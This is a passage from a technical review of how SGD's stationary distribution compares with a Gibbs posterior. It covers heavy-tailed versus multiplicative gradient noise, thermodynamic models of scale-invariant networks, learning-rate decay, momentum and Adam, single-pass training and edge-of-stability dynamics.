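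Heavy-tailed noise would have large consequences for the endpoint claim. A single step could carry the weights out of a basin of width $\ell$, with a probability proportional to $(\eta/\ell)^\alpha$, however high the barrier. At $\alpha=1.5$, halving the learning rate would make the expected time to escape 2.8 times as long. With light-tailed noise, the same change could lengthen it by a factor of millions. How long SGD stayed in a basin would depend mainly on the basin's width, whereas the probability the posterior assigns to a basin also depends on its depth.

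Chen, Qu and Gong report supporting evidence. A stable distribution fitted their minibatch gradients far better than a Gaussian, with $\alpha=1.09$ in the first 1,000 steps and 1.58 in the last 1,000. But they appear to have fitted the gradients of all the weights together, and a mixture of Gaussians with different widths also has more extreme values than a single Gaussian. For example, if half the weights have Gaussian gradients with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have Gaussian gradients with a standard deviation of 10, values beyond 30 are about 55 times as common as in a single Gaussian with the same variance, although no weight has heavy-tailed noise.

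With a fixed dataset, the gradient noise cannot literally have infinite variance, because only finitely many minibatches are possible and so the gradient at any given weights has a largest value. The dispute is therefore about whether a stable law describes the noise well over the range that matters for training.

Huang and Deng say the question is still actively debated and list other explanations. One is multiplicative noise, whose strength depends on the weights, as in the single-weight regression with its power-law tail. In language models, researchers have attributed heavy-tailed gradients to word frequencies. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, so a weight that matters only for a rare token gets a large gradient in the few minibatches that contain that token.

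Frequent escapes from minima are not decisive evidence for heavy-tailed stable noise, because multiplicative noise, which grows with the loss, may also cause them. Huang and Deng describe a calculation by Mori and colleagues for noise of this kind, which arises with squared error. The escape rate then depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the barrier and the loss at the minimum, and it changes as a power of the learning rate instead of exponentially. Both heavy-tailed and multiplicative noise contradict the assumption of constant Gaussian noise, so neither explanation would justify using the Gibbs posterior.

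### Thermodynamic descriptions of trained networks

Some researchers have tried to describe SGD's stationary state with a few overall quantities, as physicists describe a gas. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, 2025) studied networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive constant. Normalisation layers give many networks approximately this property. According to Corlouer and colleagues, a separate 2025 paper by Sadrtdinov and others modelled SGD's final distribution as a compromise between energy and entropy, expressed as a Helmholtz free energy $U-TS$.

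In a scale-invariant network the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step makes the vector longer. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shortens it. With $d$ weights and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per direction, measured at unit length, the two effects balance at a radius $r$ with

$$r^4=\frac{\eta\sigma^2(d-1)}{2\lambda}.$$

The noise moves the direction of the vector more when the vector is short, so the temperature is

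$$T=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2r^2}=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}}.$$

With $\lambda$ as pressure and $r^2/2$ as volume, the balance becomes the ideal gas law, and $(d-1)/2$ is the gas constant. Under isotropic Gaussian noise, the stationary distribution over directions is a Gibbs distribution, proportional to $e^{-L/T}$, and the system minimises a free energy in which $U$ is the average loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with three weights and artificial isotropic noise.

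For real networks, they no longer assume that the noise is isotropic, only that its total variance is constant over the sphere. The energy is then a multiple of Chaudhari and Soatto's effective potential $\Phi$, not the training loss. Because $\Phi$ is unknown, they could not check whether the networks minimise the free energy. They trained a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps, at many constant learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The radius agreed closely with the formula except when the learning rate and weight decay were both large. But contrary to the theory, $\sigma^2$ changed with these settings, so they had to use its measured value to calculate each temperature. At strong weight decay, the temperature sometimes fell as the learning rate rose.

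They also tested a relation between the entropy $S$ of the weights and the two settings,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\eta}-\frac{\partial S}{\partial\log\lambda}=\frac{d-1}{2},$$

and report that it held within about 3%, after smoothing noisy entropy estimates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the relation follows from scale invariance alone. Multiply the starting weights by $k$, the learning rate by $k^2$ and the weight decay by $1/k^2$. Since the gradient shrinks by a factor $k$, every later position is exactly $k$ times the old one, for any sequence of minibatches. The distribution over directions doesn't change, and the entropy rises by $(d-1)\log k$, which is the relation above. It holds for any noise and any stationary distribution, so the agreement validates the entropy estimates more than it does the thermodynamics.

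### Learning-rate decay

All these theories describe training at a constant learning rate, but most training runs lower it towards zero. Huang and Deng compare the effect of lowering it to the freezing of a glass, because the weights stop crossing barriers before they reach equilibrium. The weights also fail to reach equilibrium within a single quadratic basin, where this can be calculated.

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from $\eta_0$ to zero over $K$ steps. Along a direction with curvature $a$ and noise variance $c$, the weights follow the shrinking stationary distribution until the remaining steps are too small to move them much. If $a\eta_0K$ is large, their final variance is

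$$\frac{\sqrt\pi}{4}\,\frac{c}{B}\,\sqrt{\frac{\eta_0}{K}}\;a^{-3/2}.$$

In a direction with curvature $a$, a Gibbs posterior has variance proportional to $a^{-1}$. SGD with isotropic noise would match this at a constant learning rate. If the learning rate instead decays linearly, a direction with a hundredth of the curvature of another ends up at ten times its effective temperature, so no single inverse temperature $\beta$ fits both.

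When the noise is proportional to the curvature, linear decay has the opposite effect: it brings the shape of the distribution closer to the posterior's, though it also shrinks the whole distribution. The final variance is proportional to $a^{-1/2}$, whereas SGD at a constant rate gives the same variance in every direction. The calculation leaves out directions so flat that they never equilibrate. Chen, Qu and Gong found that runs with learning rates below 0.05 did not reach the slow phase of diffusion within 500 epochs, which suggests that there may be many such directions.

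### Momentum and Adam

Momentum with coefficient $m$ multiplies the stationary variances by about $1/(1-m)$, which a change in $\beta$ can absorb. It also makes the weights oscillate. On a quadratic loss, this happens in every direction where

$$\eta a>(1-\sqrt m)^2 .$$

For $m=0.9$, the threshold for $\eta a$ is 0.0026, so at a learning rate of 0.1 any curvature above 0.026 causes oscillation. With $\eta a=0.1$, one oscillation takes about 20 steps, during which its amplitude falls by nearly two-thirds unless new noise sustains it.

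Kunin and colleagues observed such oscillations in ResNet-18 and attribute them to probability currents in the space of positions and velocities. These currents don't by themselves contradict the Gibbs posterior. A particle on a spring in a warm fluid also circulates in that space, because its velocity carries it past the lowest point, yet its positions follow a Gibbs distribution exactly. The currents described earlier, which arise when $C$ and $A$ have different eigenvectors, are instead flows between positions. Detecting them requires comparing how often the weights move around a loop in each direction, after removing the effect of momentum.

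Adam divides the step for each weight by the root of a running average of its squared gradient. Near a minimum, that average is close to the noise variance $c/B$, so the step size becomes $\eta\sqrt{B/c}$ and the variance of the weight becomes

$$\frac{\eta\sqrt c}{2a\sqrt B}.$$

The temperature of a run with Adam depends on $\eta/\sqrt B$ instead of $\eta/B$, so a value of $\beta$ derived for SGD does not apply. If $C=A$ and the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights, Adam and linear learning-rate decay each correct half of the error in shape when used alone, and three-quarters when used together.

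| Method, with $C=A$ | Variance of the weights | Error in relative variance when one curvature is 100 times another |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, constant rate | Same in every direction | 100 |
| SGD, linear decay | $a^{-1/2}$ | 10 |
| Adam, constant rate | $a^{-1/2}$ | 10 |
| Adam, linear decay | $a^{-3/4}$ | 3.2 |
| Gibbs posterior | $a^{-1}$ | 1 |

In this idealised case, ordinary practice resembles the posterior more closely than does the constant-rate SGD that theorists usually study. Real networks may not behave this way, because their steep directions usually combine many weights and Adam can only rescale each weight separately.

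Adam also differs from SGD when a network fits every example. SGD's noise vanishes and its weights settle at a point, but Adam divides each gradient by the gradient's own size. At a constant learning rate, its steps therefore stay near $\eta$ until the gradients are as small as the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The thermodynamic theory of Sadrtdinov and colleagues does not cover momentum or Adam, and they name both as subjects for future work.

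### A single pass over the data

Training a large language model usually uses most of the text only once. This removes two difficulties, because fresh minibatches are independent, so the cancellation within each epoch disappears, and the network cannot eliminate the noise by memorising its examples.

But a single pass creates a problem for the choice of $\beta$. After $S$ steps the network has seen $n=BS$ examples, and the posterior for those examples narrows as $n$ grows. SGD's variance at a constant learning rate doesn't. In the isotropic case, the matching inverse temperature is

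$$\beta=\frac{2B}{n\eta c}=\frac{2}{\eta cS},$$

which falls throughout the run. With $\eta=0.01$ and $c=1$, it is 0.2 after 1,000 steps and 0.002 after 100,000. A fixed $\beta$ would require a learning rate that falls as $1/S$.

The measurements by Kunin et al., Chen et al., Feng et al. and Sadrtdinov et al. all come from image classifiers trained for many passes over their data. They don't show whether the weights of a large language model vary more along steep directions or flat ones at the end of a single pass with Adam and a decaying learning rate.

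### Large steps at the edge of stability

Gradient descent on the full dataset has no minibatch noise, but the learning rate $\eta$ still influences where it ends. In many networks, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$, then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability, because gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss with curvature above $2/\eta$.

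The network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, shows how a run can move from a sharp minimum to a flatter one. The loss is $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, so every point with $uv=1$ is a minimum with curvature $u^2+v^2$. At $\eta=0.5$ the limit on curvature is 4. A run that starts at $u=2.2$ and $v=0.46$ is close to a minimum with curvature 5.0. The product $uv$ overshoots 1 by a larger amount at almost every step for about ten steps. As in the law of balance, each step multiplies $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta^2g^2$, where $g=uv-1$, so the large oscillations bring $u^2$ and $v^2$ closer together. The curvature drops below 4, the oscillations die out, and the run settles at a minimum with curvature 2.9.

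The Gibbs posterior has no counterpart to this process, because the selection depends on the learning rate and there is no noise from which to define a temperature. At $\eta=0.3$ the limit would be 6.7, and the same run would have stayed at the sharper minimum.

For smaller steps, Huang and Deng describe a correction to the loss. Gradient descent with a finite learning rate approximately follows the continuous gradient flow of

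$$L+\frac\eta4\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

At an exact minimum the added term is zero, so it does not favour one minimum over another. With shuffled minibatches, the correction involves the squared gradients of the separate minibatches, which stay positive at a minimum where the examples' gradients differ. This favours regions with less gradient noise, and often flatter ones. Researchers could include the correction in a posterior by replacing the loss, but the new loss would depend on the learning rate and batch size, so two runs on the same data with different settings would no longer share a posterior.
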